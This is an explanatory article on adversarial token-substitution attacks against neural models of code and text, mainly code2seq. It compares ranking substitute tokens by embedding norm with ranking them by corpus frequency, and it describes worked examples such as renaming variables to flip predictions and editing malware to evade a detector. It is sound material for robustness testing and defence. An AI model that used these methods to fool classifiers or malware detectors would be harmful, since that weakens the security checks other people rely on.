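# Choosing substitute tokens for adversarial attacks by embedding norm or corpus frequency

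## What a token substitution attack is and what has to be chosen

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, although a person would say that nothing important has changed. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where tiny changes to pixel values can flip a classifier's decision while the picture looks the same. Text and program code consist of discrete symbols that can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attacks on them replace whole symbols. In a token substitution attack, the attacker replaces a word in a text, or a name in a program, and leaves the rest unchanged.

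The attacker must then choose a replacement from many thousands of tokens. Two rules for choosing take little computation. One is to favor tokens with long embedding vectors, and the other is to favor tokens that occur often in the training data.

### One renamed variable

The Java method below multiplies the numbers in a list. A blank stands where its name, `computeProduct`, would be.

```java
public int ______(List<Integer> ints) {
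    int product = 1;
    for (int i : ints) {
        product *= i;
    }
    return product;
}
```

*code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network of the same name that fills such blanks by predicting a method's name from its body. In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020) gave this method to a code2seq model trained on about 16 million Java methods. The model predicted `product`, which is close to the real name. When they renamed the variable `product` to `identify` throughout, the prediction became `getIdentify`.

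Renaming a local variable doesn't change what the program does, because the name is there for human readers. The compiler requires only that the name be legal, be the same at every occurrence, and not collide with another name in the same scope. The attacker can use any name that meets these requirements.

A wrong method name does little harm, but mistakes by other models of code can do more. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, describe an attacker who edits a malicious program until a detector classifies it as benign. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked a model that predicts which variable belongs in a gap in C# code. They renamed a local variable in one method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and the model then filled a gap in a different method with the wrong field.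 That field had the right type, so the code compiled despite the bug.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker decides beforehand what the wrong output should be or contain. The `identify` example from STRATA is targeted, since the goal was to make that word appear in the predicted name. Yefet et al. chose `contains` as the target prediction for a sorting method. Renaming the method's variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction from `sort`, at 98.54% probability, to `contains`, at 99.97%.

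Attacks on ordinary text are similar but allow fewer substitutes. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) gives the example of replacing "wonderful" with "wondrous" in a text whose sentiment a classifier has to judge. The replacement must keep the meaning, because otherwise a changed prediction may be correct. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, therefore consider at most 50 near-synonyms for a word and discard any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. These filters don't apply to variable names, so attacks on code can use nearly the whole vocabulary.

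### Choosing the position and choosing the substitute

Every attack of this kind requires choosing which position to change and what to put there. Srikant and colleagues call these choices site selection and site perturbation, and illustrate them with a three-line function that sets `b = 0` and then `r = b + 5`. The function has five possible sites, which are the two variables and three places where an attacker could insert a harmless print statement. Renaming `b` to `world` and inserting a statement that prints "set" changes the predicted function name from `foo` to `delete`.

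They write the attacked program as

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

where P is the sequence of symbols in the original program. The vector z has a 1 at each position that the attacker changes and a 0 elsewhere, and a limit k caps the number of changes. For each position, u records one symbol from the vocabulary. Where z is 0 the original symbol stays, and where z is 1 the symbol from u takes its place. If a variable occurs twice, both positions get a 1, since renaming only one of them would break the program.

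*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) makes the same separation using a "sketch", a program with holes in it. In the line `if (x > 0) y = false`, each variable becomes a hole, and a separate search finds names to fill the holes.

Embedding norm and corpus frequency rank the possible entries of u, the substitutes, but don't help choose z, the positions. Position also affects the result. In one example from Srikant and colleagues, where the model predicts `set item` for the original program, the substitute `virtualname` has no effect at a randomly chosen variable but succeeds when an optimiser picks the position. A fair comparison between two ways of choosing substitutes therefore has to pick positions by the same rule for both. Springer and colleagues do this by renaming one randomly chosen local variable.

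A rule that takes little computation is attractive because there are so many possible substitutes. The smallest code2seq model in the STRATA experiments has a vocabulary of 71,766 tokens. About 40,000 of the test methods contain a local variable, so trying every token once in each of them would take almost three billion predictions, even with names limited to a single token. Practical attacks narrow the search by using the model's gradient or querying the model repeatedly, but both require more computation for every new input. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 1,134 queries to attack one film review when the classifier was BERT, a widely used language model.

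### Tokens, embeddings and the two scores

A token is a unit of text that has its own vector in a model. An identifier is a whole name in a program and may consist of several tokens. code2seq splits identifiers at the capital letters of camelCase and at underscores, so `product` is one token, `ArrayList` is two, and `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` is five. In papers on code2seq, "token" often means the whole identifier and "subtoken" means one of its parts. This difference matters when comparing their figures with those from other papers.

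A token's embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. The model stores the embeddings in a table with one row per token, and its first step is to look up the row for each token in the input. In code2seq each row has 128 numbers. A model that also produces text may have a second table for its output, as code2seq does. Other models use one table for both, which is called weight tying.

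The embedding norm is the ordinary geometric length of a row. For an embedding e with d numbers,

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

so the row (3, 4) has norm 5. Unless the output table is named, the norm means that of the row in the input table. Corpus frequency is simpler still: the number of times a token occurs in a body of text, usually the model's training data. For classifiers there is also class-relative frequency, which measures how much more often a token occurs in examples of one class than in those of another.

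The attacker ranks tokens by either score and draws substitutes from the top n, called the candidate list. The attacker cares about impact, which is the measured change in the model's output or accuracy when a given substitute is inserted. Norm and frequency are proxies for impact that take very little computation, but whether they track it has to be tested experimentally.

### How code2seq works and how its errors are counted

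code2seq does not take in a program as a line of text. It starts from the abstract syntax tree, the structure that a compiler builds from source code, in which the leaves hold names, types and constants and the inner nodes stand for constructions such as loops and assignments. From this tree the model samples 200 pairs of leaves and follows the path through the tree that connects each pair. In the method above, one such path runs from `product` through the assignment node to `i`.

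For each path, the model combines a vector for the sequence of nodes along it with a vector for each of the identifiers at its two ends. An identifier's vector is the sum of its tokens' embeddings. Only the first five tokens count, according to Springer and colleagues. A second network, the decoder, then produces the method name token by token, weighting the paths differently at each step. A variable that occurs several times lies at the end of many paths, so renaming it changes all of them.

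Alon and colleagues removed parts of the network and measured how far F1 fell on a validation set. It fell from 0.532 to 0.261 without identifiers, types or constants, but only to 0.485 when they kept the names and removed the tree paths. The model therefore relies mostly on the words at the leaves. However, the drop to 0.261 overstates the role of local variables, because the same cut also removed types and the names of the library functions that a method calls, which an attacker can't change by renaming a variable.

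F1 is the score that most of the code experiments report. It compares the tokens of the predicted name with those of the true name, ignoring case and running from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of predicted tokens that belong to the true name, recall is the share of the true name's tokens that the prediction contains, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the renamed-variable example from the beginning, the method's true name is `computeProduct`. Before the attack the model predicted `product`, which has precision 1, recall ½ and F1 of about 0.67. After the attack it predicted `getIdentify`, which shares no token with the true name, so F1 fell to 0. A lower F1 after an attack means a stronger attack. If the model already scored 0 on a method, however, a substitution can only leave the score unchanged or accidentally improve it, so it also helps to know how often the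 prediction changed at all.

Alon and his co-authors trained code2seq on three collections of open-source Java code, and the later attacks use the same three. In each collection, the methods used for testing come from projects that are not in the training data.

| Collection | Java projects | Methods, approx. | F1 of code2seq without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 11 | 700,000 | 0.430 |
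| Java-med | 1,000 | 4 million | 0.532 |
| Java-large | 9,500 | 16 million | 0.592 |

### What the attacker has access to

The model under attack is called the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the target model's parameters, while in a black-box attack they can't. Computing embedding norms requires white-box access, but only to the embedding table, and the attacker doesn't have to run the model. Counting token frequencies requires a corpus but no access to the model's parameters.

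Whether a frequency attack counts as black-box depends on the definition. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, defines a black-box attacker as one who has neither the training data nor the parameters and can only send queries and observe outputs. Jin and colleagues define it the same way. By that definition, an attack that counts tokens in the target's own training data is not black-box. STRATA calls such an attack black-box anyway, but it also reports a stricter version that uses counts from a Java collection the target was not trained on.

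An attacker without access to the target can work on a surrogate, a similar model that the attacker can inspect. Yefet and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the attacker queries the target, trains an imitation on its answers, builds adversarial examples against the imitation, and uses them on the target. With a norm or frequency list, the attacker carries over a ranking of tokens instead of finished examples. Transfer is the extent to which tokens chosen on one model or corpus also affect another model. It is most of what makes such a list useful in practice, because an attacker who can fully inspect the target has stronger methods.

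### The question, and who needs the answer

Can a score computed once per token, without gradients or queries, identify the tokens that change a model's output? Does the resulting list of tokens also work on a model other than the one used to make it?

A token's norm and frequency are the same in every program, but its impact depends on the program and on the variable it replaces. A list chosen by either score can therefore, at best, contain tokens with high impact on average over many inputs, and it will often be wrong about a particular one. A single success is also weak evidence that a score works. Replacing the variable name `product` with `identify` changed the prediction from `product` to `getIdentify`, but a random word might have spoiled the prediction too, because any replacement removes the clue that the variable name gave about what the method computes. We can conclude that a score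 helps only if its list beats a random-token control, which is the same attack with substitutes drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

The most direct use for a list that passes is robustness testing. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a developer relies on a model to explain unfamiliar code. The model should not give completely different explanations for nearly identical pieces of code, and an attack that needs little compute can quickly check a large test set for such failures.

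Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data so that the model learns to withstand them, benefits even more from attacks that need little computation. Its plain form attacks every program in every training batch, which Ramakrishnan and his co-authors found far too slow when each attack used a full search. Drawing names from a fixed list adds almost no computation.

The last use of a list of high-impact tokens is to detect attacks. Yefet and his co-authors tested filters that find suspicious names and mask them before a finished model processes the code. Such a filter could use the list to decide which names to look for. It could hardly flag every occurrence of a listed token, though, especially if the list were made by frequency, because honest programmers use those tokens often. The filter would also have to check whether the name fits the surrounding code.

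## Scoring tokens by the length of their embedding vectors

To rank tokens by norm, an attacker reads the model's input embedding table, computes the length of every row and sorts the rows. With Python's NumPy library this takes three lines:

```python
norms = np.linalg.norm(input_table, axis=1)
ranking = np.argsort(-norms)      # longest first
candidates = ranking[:n]
```

For the smallest code2seq model in the STRATA experiments, computing the lengths of all the embedding vectors takes about nine million multiplications. The attacker has to remove a few rows of the embedding matrix before taking the top n. One is the row for "unknown", the label that code2seq gives to all tokens too rare to have their own row. Others are the rows for Java keywords such as `int`, which can't be variable names by themselves.

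### Input table or output table

If the weights are untied, the norms of the two tables mean different things. A substitution changes which row of the input table enters the model. The output table matters only at the end, where a typical language model multiplies its final vector by each row to score each possible next token. The length of an output row affects how strongly the model can favor or reject that token as a prediction, which is of no direct use to someone inserting tokens into the input. In code2seq, the output table also wouldn't cover most of the candidates, because the code that Alon and colleagues published allows 190,000 tokens in the input table and 27,000 in the output table by default.

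Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) show how different the input and output tables can be in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They studied OLMo-1B, an open language model that exists in a tied and an untied version. In the untied version, they fitted the linear map that best turns input vectors into output vectors and then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only 0.574. After 10,000 training steps, the input norms still lay close together, around 0.8 to 1.0, and the input table had barely moved from its random starting values, so ranking tokens by input norm would have given a mostly random order. The output norms had spread out and varied with token frequency.

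That was an early checkpoint, and the finished model's input table may be more informative. But other models have slow-moving rows too. Springer and colleagues found that about 90% of the vectors in the code2seq model trained on Java-small had hardly changed by the end of training. In such a model, the top of a norm ranking can still be meaningful because a minority of vectors moved a long way, but the order further down is mostly noise.

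A tied model uses one table for both input and output, but the table's norms have more to do with output. The tied OLMo table had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output table and 0.525 with its input table. Lopardo and colleagues also found that about 70% of the training signal in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. They ran no attacks, so whether this makes the norm a worse proxy in tied models is an open question.

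Tied and untied embeddings are both common, so it helps to check the model's configuration first. GPT-2 and BERT tie their input and output embeddings. Qwen3 models do so up to 4 billion parameters and use separate tables from 8 billion upwards. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2 as untied.

### Why a long vector might have more impact

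Let e_old be the vector of the original token and e_new that of the substitute. The loss L is a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. Its gradient g, taken at the position of the token, lists how fast L rises with each coordinate of the vector there. For a small change,

L(e_new) − L(e_old) ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

The term e_old · g is the same for every substitute, so the comparison between substitutes depends only on

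e_new · g = ‖e_new‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between e_new and g. If a variable occurs several times, g is the sum of the gradients at all its occurrences. An attacker who can compute g can rank tokens by this product. The norm score keeps the factor ‖e_new‖ and ignores cos θ.

If the directions of the embeddings are random relative to g, cos θ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.09 for the 128 dimensions of code2seq. The typical size of e_new · g is then ‖e_new‖ ‖g‖ / √d, which grows in proportion to the norm. The sign doesn't depend on the norm, so a vector twice as long typically changes the loss by twice as much but is equally likely to raise or lower it.

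A two-dimensional example shows how ranking by norm can fail. Suppose the gradient of the loss for one input is g = (1, 0). The vector (0.5, 3) has norm 3.04 and contributes 0.5 to the loss, while (1.5, 0) has norm 1.5 and contributes 1.5. Ranking by norm puts (0.5, 3) first, although it adds only a third as much to the loss. The vector (−0.5, 3) has the same norm and would rank equally high, but it lowers the loss. For another input with gradient (0, 1), the norm ranks the first two vectors correctly, because (0.5, 3) contributes 3 and (1.5, 0) contributes nothing.

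Choosing a token with a long embedding vector is therefore a guess that it will have a large effect across many inputs. A token's squared contribution, averaged over a set of inputs, is eᵀMe, where e is its embedding vector and M is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g. If the gradients point equally in all directions, M is a multiple of the identity matrix and the average is proportional to ‖e‖², so ranking tokens by norm is the same as ranking them by average squared contribution. If the gradients cluster in a few directions, length in other directions adds little to the contribution.

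The embeddings' directions aren't random either. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that frequent and rare words tend to occupy different regions of the space. If the longest vectors in a table share a direction, they all change the loss of a given input in the same way, and a list of tokens chosen by norm could do much better or much worse than the random-direction argument predicts.

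Substitutions that raise or lower the loss at random still reduce accuracy, because raising the loss can flip a correct prediction, while lowering it leaves the prediction correct. Suppose that a prediction flips when the loss rises by more than some margin, and that the changes in loss from different substitutes follow a normal distribution with mean zero. If the margin is two standard deviations, 2.3% of substitutes flip the prediction. Doubling all the norms doubles the standard deviation, so the same margin is now one standard deviation and the share rises to 16%. A targeted attack also needs a change in the right direction, which the length of the embedding vector doesn't determine.

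### Repeated tokens in code2seq

code2seq gives the attacker a way to make vectors longer than any row in the table, because it adds up the embeddings of an identifier's first five tokens without dividing by their number.

By the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖, with equality only if a and b point in the same direction or one of them is zero. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have norm 5, but they are perpendicular, so their sum (7, 1) has norm 7.07. Adding (3, 4) to itself gives (6, 8), which has norm 10. If the embeddings of five different tokens each have norm r and are roughly perpendicular, their sum has norm about √5 · r ≈ 2.2r. Repeating one of those tokens five times gives a sum with norm exactly 5r.

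Springer and colleagues use this argument to build names such as `identifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentify`. They call this strategy "5-same" and compare it with "5-diff", which joins five separately drawn tokens, and "single", which uses one. In code2seq, repeating the token with the highest norm five times gives the longest vector any name can have, and a sixth copy adds nothing. Repetition also multiplies e · g by five, whether it is positive or negative, so as far as the linear approximation holds, it amplifies the token's effect, whether harmful or helpful.

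That linear approximation is accurate only for small changes. To combine the vector of a path with those of the identifiers at its two ends, code2seq multiplies them by a learned matrix and applies tanh to each coordinate of the result. Nothing scales down a long identifier vector before the multiplication, so it can outweigh both the path and the other identifier. But tanh keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1. Its slope at 0 is 1, so the linear approximation predicts that increasing an input from 0 to 3 raises the output by 3, while the actual rise is 0.995. Once most coordinates are close to 1 or −1, making the identifier vector longer has almost no effect, and its influence depends almost entirely on its direction.

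The first-order argument is therefore least accurate for the names that 5-same produces, but there is another reason to expect these names to do damage. If the variable name alone determines nearly all the coordinates of the combined vector, that vector retains little information about the path or the other identifier. The model then loses that information for every path that ends at the variable.

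Summation may also affect which tokens have long vectors. A longer vector contributes more to a sum, so training could lengthen the vectors of the tokens that matter most for the prediction. Springer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why high-norm tokens worked on code2seq but had no advantage on a model that processes tokens one after another.

### What normalisation layers remove

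Current language models are mostly transformers, which process a text through a stack of layers and in which each position gathers information from other positions by a mechanism called attention. Unlike code2seq, they repeatedly rescale their vectors. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

The mean and variance are computed over the coordinates of the single vector x. The model learns γ and β, which each have one number per coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, a common alternative, does not subtract the mean or add β, and it divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

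If x becomes ten times as long, so does the divisor, and the result stays the same except for the tiny effect of ε. With γ set to 1, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13). When a model normalises a token's vector alone and uses only the result, the vector's length has almost no effect on the output. The first-order formula still predicts that doubling e_new doubles its contribution, which is wrong in this case.

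The norm keeps some influence if the model adds another vector before it normalises. GPT-2 adds a position vector p, which depends on where the token stands in the text, to the token's embedding e. With p = (0, 1) and e = (1, 0), the sum points 45 degrees away from e. With e = (3, 0) the angle falls to 18 degrees, and with e = (30, 0) to 2 degrees. A larger norm brings the sum closer to the token's direction, but once e is much longer than p, lengthening it further changes little. BERT normalises a similar sum before its first layer.

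Models that use rotary position embeddings, such as Llama, encode position inside the attention computation and add nothing to the token's vector e at the start. After normalisation, their first layer therefore receives only the direction of e, rescaled. The original e remains in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The second layer normalises the sum of e and the first layer's output, and the longer e is, the smaller that output's share of the sum. The representation at that position therefore stays closer to the original token and takes on context more slowly. This could make a substitute with a long vector more disruptive, but the effect is much weaker than in code2seq, where length goes directly into the sum.

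*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of embedding norms in GPT-2. In detokenization, a model's early layers reassemble words that were split into tokens, such as "Liber" and "tarian". The paper studies this process using only the first layer's weights, without running the model. Across the vocabulary, the norms of the token embeddings had a variance of 0.19. Dividing each vector by its standard deviation, the step in LayerNorm that removes scale, reduced the variance to 0.00.

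This calculation leaves out the position vectors. Kamoda and colleagues justify this by noting that position vectors have nearly the same variance everywhere and hardly covary with the token vectors. The main exception is the first position, whose vector has a much higher variance, so a substitute at the very start of a text should have less weight in the sum than the same token later on.

They also found that a token's properties can affect the model without affecting the token's normalised length. Part of the attention score in GPT-2 depends only on the token receiving attention, not on the one attending to it. Even after LayerNorm, this part had a rank correlation with token frequency of −0.68 in one of the first layer's twelve attention heads and −0.31 in another head. Rarer tokens therefore tend to get more attention in these heads. Since the norms are equal by then, the difference must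 come from the directions of the vectors.

### Norm as information gain

Research unrelated to attacks also provides evidence that norms are meaningful. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2023) studies skip-gram embeddings, an early kind of word vector. A skip-gram model learns to distinguish the real neighbors of a word from randomly drawn words. It gives each word w a vector u_w and a second vector v_w for when the word appears as a neighbor.

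The information gain of a word measures how much its presence reveals about the words around it:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) · log( p(w′|w) / p(w′) )

Here p(w′) is the share of the word w′ in the whole corpus, p(w′|w) is its share among the neighbors of w, and the sum runs over all words w′. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The information gain is only 0.04 for "the", because almost anything can stand next to it, and 10.24 for "Stenella", a genus of dolphins.

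The derivation starts from a perfectly trained model, for which

p(w′|w) = ν · q(w′) · exp(u_w · v_w′)

where q is the distribution that supplies the random words and ν is the number of random words per real neighbor. The vector u_w therefore determines which neighbors the word has. If two such vectors are equal, the divergence between their neighbor distributions is zero, which is its minimum, so for nearby vectors it grows with the square of the distance between them. The next step is to compare each word with the corpus as a whole, which Oyama and colleagues represent by the frequency-weighted average vector ū. This gives

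2 · KL(w) ≈ (u_w − ū)ᵀ G (u_w − ū)

where G is the covariance matrix of the neighbor vectors v. The right-hand side is a squared length, measured from ū and with extra weight on directions in which the neighbor vectors vary a lot. It has the same form as eᵀMe in the argument about gradients, and in both cases length counts only in directions to which the rest of the model responds.

Strictly, the theory applies to this adjusted length, but the plain norm also did well in practice. On a corpus of 17 million words, a linear fit on the squared norm explained 83% of the variance in information gain (R² = 0.831) among words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

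Frequency could produce such a relationship by itself. A word that occurs ten times has few recorded neighbors, so their distribution looks unusual even if they are there by chance. To estimate this error, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus ten times, which preserves every word's frequency but destroys the connection to its neighbors. They then subtracted the average information gain in the shuffled versions from the original value. Retraining the embeddings on each shuffled corpus would have taken too much computation, so they corrected the norms by grouping words of similar frequency and subtracting the group's third percentile from each word's squared norm.

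This correction improved the results, so the norm reflects more than how often a word occurs. In a test of how well the squared norm separates proper nouns from verbs, the score rose from 0.656 to 0.842, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The result may not hold for the input table of a modern language model. According to Yokoi and colleagues, what a norm encodes depends on how the model was trained, and with the standard softmax loss for predicting words, long vectors tend to belong to frequent, uninformative words. Oyama and colleagues found that their relationship holds approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2, but they tested the vectors these models compute from the context just before making a prediction, not the input table that an attacker uses to rank tokens by norm.

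Even where norm does track information gain, information gain differs from impact, because it depends on the words that usually surround a token, while impact depends on what the model has to predict. "Stenella" strongly narrows down which words are likely to appear near it, but it should have little effect on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The word "not" should have low information gain because it fits into almost any context, yet it can reverse the meaning of a review.

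A substitute's impact also depends on the token it replaces. If an attack replaces a highly informative word with an equally informative synonym, the two vectors may be long and nearly identical, and the output will hardly change. Information gain also doesn't indicate in which direction the output will change.

code2seq comes closer to the favorable case, because its input vectors are trained to help predict method names. A long vector there might indicate that a token reveals a lot about the name, which is much nearer to what an attacker wants to know. The derivation for skip-gram doesn't establish this, however. It requires a model that multiplies a word's vector directly by the vectors of the possible outputs, and code2seq has a tanh layer and a recurrent decoder in between.

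## Scoring tokens by corpus frequency, and when frequency predicts norm

To rank tokens by frequency, an attacker needs a corpus and the target model's tokenizer, which is the program that splits text into the units the model has rows for. The attacker runs the tokenizer over the corpus, counts and sorts:

```python
from collections import Counter

counts = Counter()
for method in corpus:
    counts.update(tokenize(method))
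candidates = [token for token, _ in counts.most_common(n)]
```

Scoring tokens by frequency takes one pass over the corpus. The attacker again has to remove keywords such as `int`, which would otherwise rank near the top.

### Choices that change the counts

The first choice is how to split identifiers. In the method `computeProduct` from the beginning, counting whole identifiers gives 3 for the variable `product` and 1 for `computeProduct`. Splitting at capital letters and ignoring case gives 4 for `product` and 1 for `compute`. The difference is much larger for a token such as `get`, which mostly occurs inside longer names like `getName`. Using another model's tokenizer causes a similar problem, because some of the tokens it counts have no row in the target model's embedding table. GPT-2, for example, has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it.

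The code2seq model trains on up to 200 paths sampled from each method rather than on the method's text, so a variable at the end of many paths enters the model more often than its count in the source code suggests. Counting tokens in the preprocessed training files therefore gives a better estimate of how much training a row received than counting them in the raw code.

The training corpus is the natural one to use, but an attacker often doesn't have it. Springer and colleagues expect most Java collections to have similar token distributions, much as word frequencies are similar across collections of English text. A substitute corpus doesn't have to be huge if the attacker needs only the most frequent tokens. Yokoi and colleagues give the frequency of "the" in large English corpora as about 5.9% and that of "isotropy" as about 3.5 in a hundred million. A sample of ten million words should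 contain "the" almost 600,000 times, but it will probably not contain "isotropy" at all. Even a modest sample therefore gives a reliable order for the most frequent words, though the order of the rare ones is mostly chance. In a small corpus, a token can also rank high because a single project uses it constantly, which is a risk with Java-small because it comes from only 11 projects.

The last choice is the cutoff below which the model replaces a token with "unknown". Two rare names below it are the same input to the model, so neither belongs on a candidate list. The code2seq model trained on Java-med has a vocabulary of 181,125 tokens and the one trained on Java-large has 180,355, although Java-large contains four times as many methods. A larger collection should contain more distinct tokens, so the similar sizes probably come from the limit on the vocabulary. In Java-large, the remaining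 tokens range from fewer than 150 occurrences to more than 100 million. With a lower cutoff, the embedding table would contain many more rows that were rarely used in training.

### The frequency–norm curve in code2seq

Springer and colleagues plotted the norm of each code2seq token against its frequency and found that the norm rises with frequency but falls again for the most frequent tokens, including `get`, `set`, `string` and `void`.

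Norm rises with frequency because a token's row changes only when the token appears in the training examples, so rows for frequent tokens get more updates. To check this, Springer and colleagues started the rows of the Java-small model at random values, trained the model as usual and measured how far each row had moved. About 90% of the rows ended less than 0.05 from where they started. The other 10%, roughly 7,000 tokens, moved much further. These tokens were more frequent and ended with longer vectors.

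A row that moves by less than 0.05 changes its norm by less than 0.05, so most rows still have about the same norm as their random initial values. These initial norms are nearly equal, since the length of a vector varies by only about 4% from row to row when its 128 coordinates are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. Rare tokens should therefore form a flat band in the plot, and the curve starts to rise where tokens become frequent enough for training to move their rows.

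To explain why the norm falls among the most frequent tokens, Springer and colleagues suggest that tokens like `get` occur too often to help the model choose between method names. This fits the idea that informative tokens have long vectors. The norm could fall because `get` appears in methods of every kind, so the updates from different methods pull its row in different directions and largely cancel.

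The fall is a problem for a frequency ranking because it affects the tokens at the top of the list. Springer and colleagues expect it to do little harm because so few tokens are affected, but that depends on the length of the list. If 20 tokens lie on the falling part of the curve, they make up about 1% of a list of 1,800 but 40% of a list of 50. For a short list, it is worth checking the first few dozen entries and considering whether to skip them.

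Springer and colleagues found the curve in both code2seq and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a program's tokens in both directions. The BiLSTM doesn't sum the tokens of an identifier as code2seq does, so summation can't be necessary for the curve. But high-norm tokens were no more effective than random ones in attacks on the BiLSTM, so frequency can predict norm even in a model where norm doesn't predict impact.

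Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary are mostly rare. Yokoi and colleagues illustrate this with 50 words drawn from a list of distinct English words, which include "skookum", "rubato" and "theodosius", while 50 words drawn from running text include "the" several times. In the Java-small model, training barely changed the embedding rows of about nine out of ten random substitutes. A candidate list may therefore beat a random control simply because trained tokens have more impact than untrained ones. To test whether norm or frequency adds anything beyond that, the control would have to draw only from trained tokens.

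### Why other models show different relations

Whether frequent words get long or short vectors depends partly on whether the model can store word frequency outside the vectors. In skip-gram, the factor q(w′) already makes frequent words more probable as neighbors, so the vectors only have to represent how a word's neighbors differ from the average. Informative words, which tend to be rare, therefore have long vectors, and frequent words tend to have short ones.

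Random-walk models of text lead to the opposite prediction. Imagine that the topic of a text is a vector c of length 1 that drifts at random through the embedding space, and that the word w appears with probability exp(c · e_w) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(c · e) over the vocabulary. Over all topics, c · e_w averages 0 and has variance ‖e_w‖²/d in d dimensions. It is also close to normally distributed, so the average of exp(c · e_w) is about exp(‖e_w‖²/2d). If Z is roughly the same for every topic,

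log p(w) ≈ ‖e_w‖² / (2d) − log Z

Here the model can store a word's frequency only in that word's vector, so frequent words must have longer vectors. In 100 dimensions, a word ten times as frequent as another has a squared norm larger by about 460.

Yokoi and colleagues describe this difference as a choice of base measure, the probability each word has before the vectors have any influence. If the base measure is the real frequency distribution, the norm emphasizes informative, infrequent words. Neither theory directly covers the input embedding table of code2seq or of an untied language model, because those rows don't have to predict how often their own token occurs.

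Studies of BERT also seem to disagree, but they measured a different kind of vector, called a contextual embedding. The model computes this vector for a token inside a particular sentence, so the same token has a different one in every context. In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024), Yamagiwa and Shimodaira report that Liang and colleagues (2021) found a negative correlation between a word's frequency and the norm of its BERT embeddings. They also report that Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues (2023) found a correlation between frequency and the mean norm, but they don't describe that correlation as negative.

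It is easy to get different answers from contextual vectors, because there are at least two ways to give a token a single norm. One can compute the length of each of its vectors and average the lengths, or average the vectors and compute the length of the result. For squared lengths, the two are related by

Q = M + V

where Q is the mean squared norm, M is the squared norm of the mean vector and V is the variance of the vectors around their mean. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give the values for two words in the sixth layer of a BERT model:

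| Word | Q | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 |
| winked | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 |

"Once" ranks slightly above "winked" by Q but far below it by M, and the mean vector of "winked" is about 30% longer. "Once" is a common function word that occurs in many kinds of sentences, so its vectors point in more varied directions and partly cancel when averaged. Switching between Q and M can therefore reverse the ranking of a common and a less common word in the same model.

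In the middle layers of six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that Q varies little between tokens, while M and V trade off strongly. They attribute part of this to layer normalization, which pushes every vector toward the same length. Contextual norms are also of little use for ranking substitutes, because computing them requires running the model on many sentences, and the vector an attacker inserts is a row of the input table.

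Claims about the input table sometimes rest on evidence about other vectors. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) study why embeddings tend to crowd into a narrow cone. They take it as established that frequent tokens have smaller norms, citing Oyama and colleagues, who studied static word vectors from skip-gram, a much simpler model, and Liang and colleagues, who studied contextual vectors from BERT. This evidence doesn't show that a transformer's input rows follow the same rule.

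Bernas and colleagues measured how much each token's row in the input table moved during training. Using versions of a model saved at different points after the warm-up phase, they computed each row's mean distance from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which predict the next token, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency, so the rows of frequent tokens tended to move less. For the two EuroBERT models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the different training task and a more balanced mix of languages may explain the weaker trend.

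This can be reconciled with the code2seq result, where frequent tokens moved the most, because Springer and colleagues measured the total distance from the random start, while Bernas and colleagues left out the early part of training. Both results fit a sequence in which frequent tokens move a long way early on and then settle, while rare tokens get their few updates throughout the run. Neither measurement shows how long the vectors of frequent tokens are in a transformer.

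The table below lists the results by the type of vector.

| Source | Vector | Relation to frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Input rows of code2seq and a BiLSTM | Norm rises, then falls for the most frequent tokens |
| Oyama and colleagues | Static skip-gram vectors | Norm grows with information gain, so it tends to be larger for rare words |
| Random-walk theory | One static vector per word | Norm grows with frequency |
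| Liang and colleagues | Contextual vectors in BERT | Negative correlation with norm |
| Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues | Contextual vectors in BERT | Correlation with mean norm |
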